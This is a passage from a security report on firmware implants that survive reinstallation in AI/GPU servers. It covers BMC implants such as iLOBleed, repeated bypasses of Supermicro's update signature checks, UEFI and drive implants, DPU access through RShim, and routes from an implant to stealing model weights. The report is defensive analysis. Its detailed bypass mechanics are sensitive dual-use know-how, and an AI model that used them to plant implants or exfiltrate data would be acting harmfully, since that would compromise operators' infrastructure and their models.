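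An attacker can also alter the BMC's configuration instead of its firmware. The settings stored in a BMC's flash sometimes include files that the BMC runs when it starts. Firmware updates usually preserve these settings so that administrators don't have to re-enter them for every server. If an attacker can add a command to one of these files, the vendor's unmodified firmware will run it at every start. Like an extra BMC account, such a command survives a reinstallation of the host, and comparing the firmware with the vendor's original does not reveal it.

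The third method uses a compromised BMC to reinfect the host. BMCs have many legitimate functions that an attacker could use for this. Moore's team catalogued 1,498 command entries across 19 vendors. Of these, 252 reach the host's processors, memory or UEFI flash directly, and 405 change UEFI settings or control how the host boots. On Dell servers, the BMC also presents disk volumes to UEFI at start-up, and the host runs the software on them before its operating system loads. Dell uses this for its own maintenance tools, but a compromised BMC could supply different software. According to Eclypsium's *BMC&C*, an attacker could also use the BMC's control over UEFI to plant a malicious boot program.

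In their laboratory, Périgaud and colleagues modified iLO 4 firmware so that it could write a backdoor into the memory of a running Linux host and send it commands through a shared area of memory. A reboot removed the host's part of the backdoor, which existed only in memory, but the BMC's part stayed in flash and could put it back. After a reinstallation, the new system would be clean until the attacker chose to infect it again, and an investigator who examined only the disk might find nothing.

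Moore's team chained flaws to get administrator or root access (full control of the operating system) on several vendors' BMCs, but found it hard to get from there into the firmware and harder still to reach the host. Breaking into a BMC therefore does not automatically give an attacker a lasting implant.

### iLOBleed

The best-known BMC implant from real attacks is iLOBleed, which infected iLO 4. The Tehran security company Amnpardaz published its analysis on 28 December 2021. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which an unknown attacker hid in iLO to survive reinstallations. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* notes that all the known cases were in Iran. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that Amnpardaz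 gave no further information about the victims.

IT World Canada reported that the attackers added a malicious module, disguised as one of HPE's own, to the iLO firmware and changed several of the original modules. This gave them control of the server's hardware. In the incidents Amnpardaz described, they used it to wipe the server's disks. They also set the implant to repeat the wipe at intervals, so the disks would be erased again even after an administrator reinstalled the operating system.

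Amnpardaz found the wiping puzzling because such an implant is expensive to develop, which suggested a well-funded group, and destroying data makes discovery much more likely. The company thought the attackers were wiping the servers to hide their tracks and that they did not expect anyone to find the implant. If so, they may have used it earlier for something less noticeable, but there is no public evidence of what that was.

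iLOBleed survived firmware updates as well as reinstallations. When an administrator uploads new firmware, the software already running on the BMC receives the file, checks it and writes it to flash. iLOBleed was part of that software. It blocked the update, displayed a fake update process and then reported the new version number in the web interface and elsewhere. An administrator who checked the version afterwards would have seen exactly what they expected.

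HPE had redesigned iLO's login page, but the attackers mistakenly left the old one on infected controllers. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* shows an example that reported version 2.55 but displayed the login page of version 2.30. This mismatch was a useful sign of infection in 2021, but Critical Insight expected the attackers to correct it soon after publication. A login page that matches its version number is therefore not evidence that a controller is clean.

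Nobody has published how the attackers first got in. HPE (2022) attributed the infections to CVE-2017-12542, a flaw it had already patched, and said only iLO 4 was affected. Périgaud and colleagues had found the flaw in iLO's web server in February 2017. It let an attacker skip the login and run code on the BMC. HPE released a fixed version that May without mentioning the flaw and published a security bulletin in August. When the researchers scanned the internet in January 2018, only about a third of the 3,788 iLO 4 controllers they found had a fixed version. The attackers may also have reached iLO from a host they already controlled, through the host's internal connection to it.

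HPE advised customers to install the 2017 update. In an HPE forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a poster who said they worked for Amnpardaz explained why this might not be enough. An implant already on the controller would fake the update, and an attacker could downgrade a clean controller to a vulnerable version, infect it and then upgrade it again. Périgaud and colleagues had found that iLO 4 enforced no minimum version, which supports the point about downgrades. The newer iLO 5 has a setting that forbids them, but the poster said it was off by default.

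The poster also said the attacks had affected fully patched servers, including some Gen10 machines with iLO 5. This seems to contradict HPE, but the poster added that Amnpardaz had found the persistent malware only in iLO 4. The evidence for lasting infections therefore covers only iLO 4, while for iLO 5 there is a forum post about attacks and a plausible downgrade risk.

### How a BMC should check a signed update

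A vendor signs its firmware to prevent someone from installing an altered version. The vendor hashes the firmware and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce a new one. If an attacker changes a single bit of the firmware, the hash changes and the old signature fails verification.

Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how Supermicro's BMCs do this. Ivanov works at Binarly, a firmware-security company. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is currently running and the signature from the uploaded file. It then reads a list in the uploaded file that says where each region of the firmware begins and how long it is. It joins the signed regions together, hashes them and accepts the update only if this check succeeds:

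Verify(public key; signature; hash(region 1, region 2, ..., region n))

The weakness was that the list of bytes to hash came from the same file the BMC was checking. An attacker could move Supermicro's original code to an unused part of the file, supply a list that directed the BMC to hash it there, and put their own code where the BMC would later run it. The signature was still valid, with no flaw in the cryptography, because the hashed bytes were Supermicro's.

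Other vendors' checks fail in different ways. Moore found an update process that appeared to rely only on a checksum. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker can recompute it after changing the firmware. Another vendor's BMC read the public key from a file that a user could replace, so an attacker could sign firmware with their own key. In a third product, an attacker could overflow the BMC's memory while it was verifying the firmware file.

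Even a correct signature check at update time has two limits. Older firmware with known flaws still has a valid signature, so the BMC must also refuse downgrades. An attacker who can write to the flash by another route bypasses the check, so the machine must also check its firmware at every start, or at least record what it loaded, as measured boot does.

### Supermicro's three repairs

Supermicro took a year to fix the list of regions in its BMC firmware images. In January 2025 it released a patch for CVE-2024-10237, which NVIDIA's offensive security team had found. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could exploit the flaw to install an image that gave them lasting control of the BMC and, through it, the host. The patch restricted where regions could be located in the file and which of them could count as signed.

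Binarly bypassed this patch in May 2025. The BMC still accepted an attacker's list if it used only the permitted names and locations. In a test on Supermicro's X12STW-F board, Binarly replaced the bootloader, so its own code ran at every start.

Binarly then examined the X13SEM-F, a newer board whose documentation advertises a root of trust for the BMC. The board used a different kind of list with the same weakness, and its BMC installed and ran a kernel that Binarly had altered. The root of trust did not prevent this because at start-up it checked only the bootloader, not the kernel that the bootloader loads. An operator who sees "root of trust" on a data sheet should therefore ask how much of the firmware it covers.

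Supermicro published fixes for both flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, in September 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gives their severity scores as 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, both medium. CISA recorded no exploitation but rated the technical impact of both as total, according to assessments reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025) and MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025). The severity scores are a poor guide to how useful these flaws would be for persistence. An attacker must already be an administrator to exploit them, which understandably lowers the scores, but someone who wants to leave an implant has usually broken in already.

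In October 2025 Binarly bypassed both fixes. On the X12STW-F, Supermicro had added new checks but removed the January ones, so some of the earlier manipulation worked again. On the X13SEM-F, the BMC now checked that the signed regions included the list's location, but not that they covered the whole list. The altered kernel ran whether or not the root of trust was on. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that an attacker without a login could still trick an administrator into installing such an image.

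Supermicro released its third set of patches in January 2026, for CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) examines the new code and concludes that it fixes the problem. On the X12STW-F, the list must now be part of the signed content, so changing it also changes the hash. On the X13SEM-F, the BMC accepts only a fixed layout, which prevents an attacker from rearranging the important regions. Both boards also reject older firmware. The fixed version for the X12STW-F is 01.08.08, and the X13SEM-F version that Ivanov examined is 01.06.10.

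One of the two remaining weaknesses Ivanov pointed out is that Supermicro did not replace its signing keys. The flawed older versions therefore still have valid signatures, and the BMC rejects them only because their layout breaks the new rules. In *Broken Trust*, a Binarly conference talk, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) warn that downgrades could become possible again. With new keys, a BMC would reject the old versions whatever their layout.

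The other weakness is that Supermicro put the new checks in an ordinary software library inside the BMC's main operating system, where an attacker with root access could probably bypass them. The X13SEM-F used to do all of its validation in OP-TEE, a protected environment separate from that operating system, and Ivanov found no clear reason for the change. The fix should stop someone who uploads a malicious image in the normal way with a stolen administrator password, but it offers much less protection against someone who has used another flaw to run code as root.

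For most of 2025, an operator could have installed every Supermicro update on time and still had a BMC that accepted altered firmware. The January 2026 version prevents new infections by this route, but an implant already in place could fake the update's installation, as iLOBleed did.

Neither of the boards Binarly tested is an eight-GPU system, but Ivanov says a wide range of Supermicro products use the X12STW-F's method. The exposed GPU servers that Lava found in May also had Supermicro boards. Owners of other models need to look up the fixed version for their board.

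### Configuration that nobody signed

Moore's team found a flaw in one vendor's BMC backup function that would have been exploitable even with a perfect check on firmware. The function saves a BMC's settings to a file so that administrators can restore them after a repair or copy them to identical servers. The file had no signature to show who had made it, and the BMC ignored the checksum it computed. Several layers of obfuscation made the file hard to read, but once the team had worked out the format, they could write their own backup files.

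An attacker could use an altered backup to add a file to those the BMC runs as root at startup. This required no change to the firmware, and the file survived a reset. Moore's team confirmed the flaw, CVE-2026-65221, on about four generations of hardware and rated it medium severity. As with Supermicro's flaws, the attacker first needs an account on the BMC, but factory passwords and the login bypasses in the previous section make access easier to get.

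This implant could remain on a server even after someone reinstalls the firmware and confirms that its hash matches the vendor's. Cleaning the server must also erase the configuration area. Restoring the settings from a backup made after the break-in could bring the implant back.

An attacker may not need code that runs at start-up if a forgotten credential still works. Moore found that a Huawei BMC shipped with a default key that gave full administrator rights through SNMP, a protocol for monitoring devices. Resetting the administrator's password did not change the key, so anyone who knew it could still get in.

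### Flash implants and disk bootkits on the host

News reports often use "bootkit" for any malware that runs before the operating system, but for cleaning a server, it matters much more where the malware is stored. UEFI is in flash, while the program it starts next is on the disk, in the EFI System Partition. An implant in UEFI's flash therefore survives disk replacement, as *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) explains, whereas wiping the disk normally removes malware in that partition.

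LoJax was the first UEFI flash implant found in a real attack. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) attributes it to Sednit, a hacking group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, which used parts of the malware against a few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. ESET confirmed that the group wrote a malicious module into flash in at least one case. The group's tool worked only on machines whose flash protections were "vulnerable or misconfigured". The module wrote malware to the disk and ran it at each start, so deleting the malware from the disk would have helped only until the next reboot.

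Kaspersky found MoonBounce at the end of 2021 with a firmware scanner it had added to its security products in 2019. The attackers had changed a single component of the UEFI firmware so that the machine ran their code as it started. Kaspersky's *More elusive and more persistent* (2022) attributes the attack to APT41 with "considerable confidence" and dates the implant's first appearance to spring 2021. MoonBounce was the third known flash implant, after LoJax and MosaicRegressor. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues report that another, CosmicStrand, altered UEFI's service tables to inject malware into the operating system.

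Removing a flash implant means rewriting the chip with clean firmware, which The Record's *New MoonBounce UEFI bootkit can't be removed by replacing the hard drive* describes as a very complex process. It is often easier on a server than on a laptop, because a clean BMC can rewrite the chip remotely. Eclypsium warns that removing an implant from the BMC itself may take specialised tools and even soldering, depending on the vendor.

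BlackLotus, by contrast, is a disk bootkit. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues explain that it got past Secure Boot by using a validly signed boot program with a known flaw. Something similar is done by HybridPetya, which ESET found on VirusTotal, a site where people share suspected malware. Matrosov and Pagani say HybridPetya imitates the destructive Petya and NotPetya malware and can bypass Secure Boot on outdated systems. An up-to-date system has a list of boot programs that it must refuse even though their signatures are valid.

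Kaspersky's researchers say in Duo's *MoonBounce UEFI Malware Uncovered in Targeted Attack* that formatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system typically removes malware of this kind. The wipe has to include the boot partition, though, because an installer that reuses the existing partition may leave the bootkit in place. On a GPU server, the operating system and the cached training data are on different drives, so the administrator also needs to wipe the right one.

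UEFI is stored in flash, but an attacker can compromise it through data it reads from the disk. LogoFAIL, a set of flaws that Binarly published in 2023, affected the code that displays a manufacturer's logo during start-up. An attacker with control of the operating system could save a malformed image in the boot partition, and UEFI would run the attacker's code while trying to display the image. Wiping the disk removes the image but doesn't undo any changes the code has already made to flash.

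Flaws like this are common. Matrosov and Pagani said in their talk that, in Binarly's collection of 80,000 UEFI images, 98% of the firmware released in 2025 contained at least one high-severity vulnerability. Binarly sells tools that look for such flaws. The collection includes laptops as well as servers, so the figure is not an estimate for GPU servers, but it suggests that a determined attacker who already controls the host will often find a flaw to exploit. Matrosov and Pagani also said that the average number of flaws per image is falling.

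### Real attacks and laboratory demonstrations

| Case | Where it is stored | Evidence | Does a full disk wipe remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLOBleed | BMC firmware | Attacks in Iran since 2020 | No |
| LoJax | UEFI flash | Attacks on European governments, with at least one confirmed flash infection | No |
| MoonBounce | UEFI flash | Targeted attack, 2021 | No |
| CosmicStrand | UEFI flash | Real attacks | No |
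| BlackLotus | Boot partition on the disk | Real attacks | Yes |
| HybridPetya | Boot partition on the disk | Sample on VirusTotal, which does not prove an attack | Yes |
| Périgaud and colleagues' iLO 4 backdoor | BMC firmware | Laboratory, 2018 | No |
| Binarly's altered Supermicro firmware | BMC firmware | Laboratory, 2025 | No |
| Moore's altered configuration | BMC configuration | Laboratory, 2026 | No |

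No AI server is identified as a target in the published accounts of these cases. The HPE models that iLOBleed infected are older general-purpose servers, and the UEFI malware was mostly made for Windows, while GPU servers usually run Linux. An attacker could hide an implant in a GPU server's flash chip just as well, but would have to write new code for the later stages of the infection. Eclypsium's experiment on IBM's bare-metal cloud is closer to how companies rent GPU servers, but it was also a demonstration.

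The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Amnpardaz found iLOBleed on servers whose disks the attackers were wiping, and an implant that only copied a model would have given the server's owner much less reason to look. Kaspersky found MoonBounce because it had a scanner that examined UEFI flash. Few tools examine BMC firmware, and HPE's customers could not normally read iLO 4's firmware to check it.

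## Firmware in GPUs, network cards and drives

An implant in the firmware of a GPU, network card or drive could survive after an administrator reinstalls the host's operating system and rewrites the BMC and UEFI flash. Some of these devices are much harder to implant than others. NVIDIA's current GPUs verify a signature on each piece of firmware before running it, while a DPU in its default mode lets the host's administrator install a new operating system on the card.

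### How a data-centre GPU starts

A GPU contains several small controllers besides its arithmetic units. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and the B300, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks the firmware that the other controllers need. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources, tasks the driver used to handle. A controller called SEC2 decrypts and verifies data for confidential computing.

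NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how these fit together. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest on an H100 by intercepting traffic between the driver and the GPU and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* adds the driver's side. An NVIDIA engineer described the earliest steps in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Together they give this order:

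1. On boards that have one, a separate root-of-trust chip starts first. It controls the board's flash and authenticates FSP's firmware.
2. FSP starts from its boot ROM, permanent code inside the GPU, and authenticates the same firmware again.
3. Once the host's operating system is running, the NVIDIA driver places two more programs in host memory. It sends FSP the address of the first one, together with a hash, a public key and a signature.
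4. FSP copies this program, verifies its signature and starts it on the GSP.
5. The program copies the second one, called GSP-RM, into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it. GSP-RM then manages the GPU until the next reset.

The firmware is therefore split between the card and the host's disk. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* confirms that the GSP files come with the driver.

| Firmware or data | Where it lies between starts | What checks it |
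|---|---|---|
| FSP's boot ROM | Inside the GPU, permanently | Nothing, because nobody can rewrite it |
| FSP's firmware | Flash on the board | The separate root-of-trust chip, then FSP's boot ROM |
| The GSP's first program | The host's disk | FSP |
| GSP-RM | The host's disk | The GSP's first program |
| Settings, such as error correction and confidential-computing mode | InfoROM, a small store on the card | Not publicly documented |

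In step 4, FSP copies the program from host memory before checking it. The host's administrator can write to that memory, so if FSP checked the program there first, an attacker could replace it between the check and the copy. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that hardware prevents any change to loaded firmware until the next reset.

The public descriptions don't explain how FSP checks the public key, which arrives in the same message as the signature. A signature proves little if the sender also chooses the key, and one of the BMCs that Moore examined had a similar weakness. FSP must therefore compare the key with something it already trusts. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which implies such a comparison.

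Ampere, the generation before Hopper, starts differently. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, a program in the card's flash verifies and starts other controllers before the driver loads. The driver then starts another signed program, which verifies GSP-RM. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, from the same documentation, says that code at the highest privilege level can reach almost everything on the chip. The GPU's boot ROM checks that code's signature, so Ampere's chain of verification also starts from a component an attacker cannot rewrite.

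### What a lasting GPU implant would have to defeat

An attacker who controls the host can change the GSP files on its disk, but this invalidates the signature, so the GPU should refuse to run them. Even if a flaw let the GPU run the altered files, reinstalling the host would replace them. To persist after a reinstallation, the attacker has to change something on the card.

To run altered FSP firmware, an attacker has to get past both the separate root-of-trust chip and the GPU's own boot ROM. The chip also controls updates to the flash, so it can reject altered firmware before it is written. These checks apply whether the attacker comes through the host or the BMC. The attacker would need NVIDIA's signing key, a flaw in the code that checks the firmware, or an older firmware version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

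It is hard to tell from public documents how well NVIDIA prevents firmware downgrades. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for customers who use its confidential-computing features, going back from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is not "supported", which may or may not mean that the hardware blocks it.

Hopper firmware up to and including version 1.7.1 also has a flaw described in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23301*, as does Blackwell firmware up to 1.2.0. A misconfiguration in the VBIOS, the firmware image in the GPU's flash, could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 4.2 out of 10 and lists only denial of service as an impact. Debug modes interest attackers because they often relax other protections, but there is no public evidence that this flaw let anybody run unsigned firmware.

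An attacker might also compromise a GPU without changing its signed firmware. If the firmware had a flaw in how it read its stored settings, malformed settings in the InfoROM could trigger that flaw at every start, much as LogoFAIL used a malformed image against UEFI. No one has published such an attack on a GPU, but the possibility means that correctly signed firmware does not prove a card is clean.

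Some of the code in a GPU's flash runs on the host. The Linux kernel documentation lists a small UEFI graphics driver among the ROM images on cards with the GA102, an Ampere chip. An altered version would attack the host during start-up, and UEFI's Secure Boot, not the GPU, would have to reject it. Turning off Secure Boot therefore removes a protection against malicious cards as well as disk bootkits.

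### Four things called GPU malware

Reports of "GPU malware" usually concern something much less durable than a firmware implant.

| What the attacker has | Public example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A program running on the GPU | Bitcoin-mining Trojans; Jellyfish (2015) | Removing the malware from the host and resetting the GPU |
| Code left in GPU memory | Jellyfish, after a warm reboot | Cutting power to the GPU |
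| A compromised driver | GPUBreach (2026) | Reinstalling the host |
| Altered GPU firmware | MOLE (2025), on Arm's Mali GPUs | Reinstalling the host if the firmware is on its disk; rewriting or replacing the card if it is in flash |

In 2015, a group of developers published three experimental programs: the Linux rootkit Jellyfish (malware that hides its own presence), a keylogger and a remote-access tool for Windows. The developers said in Help Net Security's *GPU-based malware is real, say developers of PoC rootkit and keylogger* that Jellyfish was unfinished, but press coverage made it sound close to undetectable.

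McAfee Labs (2015) examined the claims with graphics specialists from Intel. A program on the GPU needs a parent process on the host, and it can reach the operating system's critical memory only if the attacker also has kernel access. If the attacker deletes the part of the program on the host to hide it, Windows by default resets the graphics card after two seconds. McAfee Labs noted that the visible signs of trouble could go unnoticed on machines with several GPUs or no screen. AI servers usually have several GPUs and no screen, so these signs are more likely to be missed on them, although the attacker still has to break into the host first.

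The developers also said that Jellyfish persisted through warm reboots, in which the machine restarts without losing power. SecurityWeek explained that the code stayed in GPU memory but could not run until a process on the host started it again. Jellyfish therefore relied on ordinary malware on the disk to persist. Start-up firmware on Ampere GPUs also overwrites GPU memory, though on consumer cards it clears only part of that memory before the driver loads.

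GPUBreach is a more recent and more powerful attack. It combines Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory through repeated access, with a flaw in NVIDIA's driver. The University of Toronto, where it was developed, reported that it took over a whole machine in under 20 seconds through an RTX A6000 workstation card. The attacker gains control of the host but would still have to get past the GPU's signature checks to leave an implant on the card.

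No one has publicly demonstrated a persistent implant in a data-centre GPU's firmware, and no publicly known attack has used one. This is probably partly because such implants are harder to build than BMC implants, which researchers have demonstrated repeatedly. But GPU firmware is also mostly closed, so few outsiders have been able to test it properly. Gu and colleagues had to infer basic facts, such as which controller does what.

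### FAARM and the gap between checking and running

MOLE, which Lu and colleagues published in 2025, is malicious firmware for Arm's Mali, a different kind of GPU found mostly in phones and other small devices. Mali contains a microcontroller that schedules work and can reach protected memory. The host's kernel driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from a file, and nothing verifies a signature.

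*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) explains that an attacker who controls the kernel can replace the firmware with their own, copy data out of protected memory at more than 40 megabytes a second, and change an AI model's results. Because the firmware file is on the host's disk, reinstalling the host should remove the attacker's version.

Hasan argues that a signature check alone would leave a gap between checking the firmware and running it. If the kernel can still write to the firmware's memory after the check, an attacker can supply genuine firmware, then overwrite it after it passes but before the microcontroller starts. An attacker could also supply an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw.

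FAARM gives the job to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, which Hasan assumes the attacker does not control. The monitor accepts firmware only if both conditions hold:

Verify(public key; signature; hash(firmware), manifest) succeeds

version in manifest > last accepted version

It then writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory, locks that memory and records the new version number. Because the kernel can no longer change the firmware, the version that passed the check should be the one that runs.

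The published procedure has two problems. It hashes the firmware before copying it into protected memory, so an attacker might change the file between those steps unless the monitor blocks access to it first. It also requires a version number higher than the last accepted one, so the device would reject its current firmware the next time it started. Both problems look easy to fix. The monitor could copy the firmware before hashing it, as NVIDIA's FSP does, and accept a version number equal to the last accepted one.

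The evidence for FAARM is also thin. Hasan emulated the whole system in software on Google Colab, with synthetic firmware and a version counter in an ordinary file. The logic rejected the firmware in all 50 attempts with tampered images and all 50 with outdated ones, and checking and locking took 1.56 milliseconds on average. But the emulation doesn't show that a real Mali chip can lock the memory in time, and Hasan says that tests on hardware are still necessary.

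The result also doesn't carry over directly to server GPUs. MOLE works because Mali's firmware has no signature check, whereas NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs check signatures on the GPU itself. AMD's GPUs also have a security processor that validates firmware for their other controllers. FAARM's secure monitor is a feature of Arm processors, but many GPU servers have Intel or AMD processors. An operator can still ask a GPU vendor Hasan's questions, particularly whether the host can change firmware after the check and whether the card rejects old versions.

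### The DPU as a separate computer

A BlueField DPU is an Arm computer that runs Linux and has its own memory and management port. In its usual mode, the Arm system controls the traffic between the host and the network. Cloud providers use the DPU to run firewalls and keep customers' networks apart without using the host's processors.

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the card's two trust settings. In the default, host-trusted mode, the host's administrator can reach the Arm cores through an internal link called RShim. NVIDIA documents how to use this link to reset the cores and install a complete system image. In zero-trust mode, the card disables RShim, restricts firmware flashing from the host and prevents the host from taking ownership of the card's ports. The card then appears to the host as an ordinary network card.

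The default is reasonable when one company runs both the host and the DPU, but a GPU cloud that rents out whole servers usually makes the customer the host's administrator. The card then trusts the customer whose traffic it is meant to control. A customer who can reach the card's Arm cores may be able to change the rules that separate customers from one another.

This access also makes the DPU a practical place for an implant. Its firmware and operating system are stored on the card, so reimaging the host doesn't change them. With RShim open, a malicious customer could install an altered system image without a vulnerability or a stolen signing key, then return the server with that image in place to handle the next customer's traffic. Even if the card verified its boot firmware, malware added to its Linux system could persist as on any other Linux machine.

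Turning on zero-trust mode afterwards would stop the next customer from accessing the DPU but would not remove an implant already on it. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the DPU's operating system and reflashing its firmware between customers. Zero-trust mode restricts access only from the host, so the operator still has to protect the card's management port and BMC.

Ordinary ConnectX cards have no separate Linux system to infect, but their firmware has flaws. Nanos and colleagues cite CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a management interface of both BlueField and ConnectX cards that may let a highly privileged local user run code. They argue that RShim gives a direct path to it, but acknowledge that NVIDIA's advisory does not name RShim as the affected part. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) describes a flaw in a B300 microcontroller associated with the ConnectX-8 cards. An attacker could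 change unsupported registers, possibly causing denial of service and data tampering. Neither description mentions a lasting implant.

### SemiAnalysis's audit of GPU clouds

Nanos and colleagues wrote their article for SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates GPU clouds. From April to July 2026, its testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers. They mostly looked for outdated software, known flaws and bad configuration, and they published the results on 30 August.

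The testers could see information about other customers on shared infrastructure, partly through open BMC networks. The article doesn't specify how many providers had this problem, or whether the testers could have logged in to a BMC or changed its firmware. Even so, it adds to what Lava and Moore found. Lava's two GPU servers exposed their BMCs to the public internet, whereas SemiAnalysis tested as a paying customer, whose access is not blocked by a firewall at the edge of the data centre.

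There is less evidence for the DPU result. SemiAnalysis checked for RShim at "only a handful of providers" and found at least one misconfigured host where the link was present. This confirms that the mistake occurs in commercial clouds, but not how common it is. The testers did not report testing whether altered software left on a DPU survives the next customer's installation. The conclusion that it would survive is an inference from where the software is stored.

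Some other findings suggest that providers' routines would not reliably catch such problems. SemiAnalysis found machines that passed between customers without a fresh installation. Only a handful of providers had an automated way to follow security bulletins, and most patched monthly or less often. One poorly rated provider had outdated ConnectX firmware and host software. On another cluster, the provider had not set the InfiniBand key that stops an unauthorised host from reconfiguring network devices. It blamed the rush to make the machines available for testing.

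The sample was not random. The providers had given SemiAnalysis clusters to test, so they may have been more confident in their systems than the average provider, or may have prepared for the tests. SemiAnalysis also sells research and did this work for ratings it publishes, so it benefits from attention to the subject. It notified every provider and, before publishing, either received written confirmation of a fix or verified the fix itself. The findings therefore describe these clouds as they were in the spring and summer of 2026. The audit did not search for existing implants.

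According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI laboratories usually rent bare-metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies and give the cloud operator only read access. This protects a laboratory from its provider's staff and from other customers on the same machine, but not from a DPU that a previous customer altered. A laboratory that takes over used servers needs to know the mode of every DPU and when it was last reinstalled, including before its own lease began.

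### Drive firmware

In February 2015, Kaspersky described the best-known case of malicious drive firmware. It came from a hacking group that Kaspersky called the Equation Group, which many researchers believe is part of the US National Security Agency. Some of the group's malware could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen brands. The altered firmware could survive formatting and a reinstallation of the operating system, and it gave the attackers a hidden storage area on the drive.

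Kaspersky found the module on only a few victims' machines and concluded that the group probably kept it for its most valuable targets. The module is good evidence that a well-funded state attacker has built and used such an implant, but it doesn't show that the technique is common. Most of the drives were the kind found in personal computers, and there is no public record of a similar implant in an AI server.

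Drive implants are difficult to find because, as Kaspersky pointed out, most drives have a command to write new firmware but none to read it back. Wiping the drive doesn't help much, because an erase command clears only the data area and the drive's own firmware carries it out. Malicious firmware could keep some of the data and report success, just as iLOBleed falsely reported successful BMC updates.

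Replacing the drive removes the implant. On a DGX B300, an administrator would have to consider all ten drives, not only the two that boot the host.

The Equation Group's module sent firmware-update commands from an infected host, and a customer with administrator rights on a rented server can often send the same kind of command. Data-centre drives now usually accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so an attacker would need a flaw in the signature check or a stolen signing key. An operator can reduce the risk by choosing drives that refuse older firmware and by blocking firmware updates from customers' systems where the drive or server supports this.

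## How an implant could copy model weights and training data

To steal a model through firmware, an attacker has to reach the memory or storage that holds the weights, read them in unencrypted form, and send them out of the data centre. Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft, even if the implant stays in place. The hardest step depends on where the implant is.

| Implant in | Can it reach the data? | Can it read the data? | Can it send the data out? |
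|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Only by getting into the host | Yes, if it controls the host | Yes, over its own network connection |
| DPU | Yes, storage traffic passes through it | Only if the traffic is unencrypted or the card does the encryption | Yes |
| Drive | Yes, anything the host saves on it | Yes, unless the host encrypts the data first | Not by itself |
| GPU | Yes, the weights are in its memory | Yes | Only through another device, such as a network card |

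These entries are inferred from how the parts connect, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a theft from start to finish. A DPU is probably the best-placed component because it handles both the data and the network traffic. A drive has no network connection, but a hidden storage area like the one the Equation Group created would suit an attacker who expects to collect the drive later. Most published research covers the BMC, which is further from the data but has many ways into the host.

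### From the BMC into the host

Most of these access routes are ordinary administrative features. Moore counted 381 entries that read the host's state, such as crash dumps and memory module details, and another 460 that operate the remote console, attached disk images and power. These are in addition to the commands that reach the host's hardware or change its boot settings.

| Path from the BMC | What it gives an attacker | Does the host have to restart? |
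|---|---|---|
| Remote screen and keyboard | Control of any session an administrator left open, otherwise a login prompt | No |
| Boot order and remote disk image | An operating system of the attacker's choice, running on the host | Yes |
| Disk volumes that the BMC supplies to UEFI | Code that runs before the operating system | Yes |
| Access to UEFI's flash | Changed settings or altered firmware | Yes |
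| DMA | Direct reading or writing of host memory | Usually not |

An attacker who boots the host from their own disk image bypasses its login prompt and can read any drive that is unencrypted or unlocks automatically. The disk volumes are the Dell maintenance feature described earlier. An attacker with access to flash can also turn off Secure Boot, as NVIDIA's researchers did, which removes an obstacle to the other methods.

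Some of these features need few rights on the BMC. In 25 of 26 product entries that Moore's team examined, the firmware lets an Operator, one level below Administrator, choose the host's boot device. In 19 of 22, it opens the host's serial console to the lowest privilege level. An ordinary user account is enough to run the commands that manage Dell's pre-boot volumes. Moore notes that these are the levels written in the firmware and that a device may enforce stricter ones. Still, anyone who gives monitoring software a "limited" BMC account should test what that account can do.

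Any method that involves a restart interrupts the host's work, so it is hard to use unnoticed during a training run. DMA appeals to attackers mainly because it can work without a restart.

### Reading host memory through HPE and Dell controllers

The best evidence that a BMC can read a running host's memory comes from HPE's iLO 4. *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4* (2019) describes how Czarny, Gazet and colleagues used this ability to rescue a server from the NotPetya ransomware, which encrypted a disk's file index but left the key in the host's memory. The researchers infected a Windows 10 server and let the malware restart it. Their modified iLO firmware then read the 32-byte key in 0.28 seconds. They also changed the ransomware's code in memory so that it decrypted the disk.

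They knew the key's exact address from studying the malware, but an attacker looking for a key on an AI server would usually have to search for it. The server was also running only the ransomware's boot program, without an operating system, so blocking HPE's driver on the host, as Moore recommends, would not have prevented this read.

Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* reports a slower speed for reading large amounts of memory, about 1 megabyte a second. The demonstration sent every request through iLO's web server, which added delay, so purpose-built malware would probably be faster.

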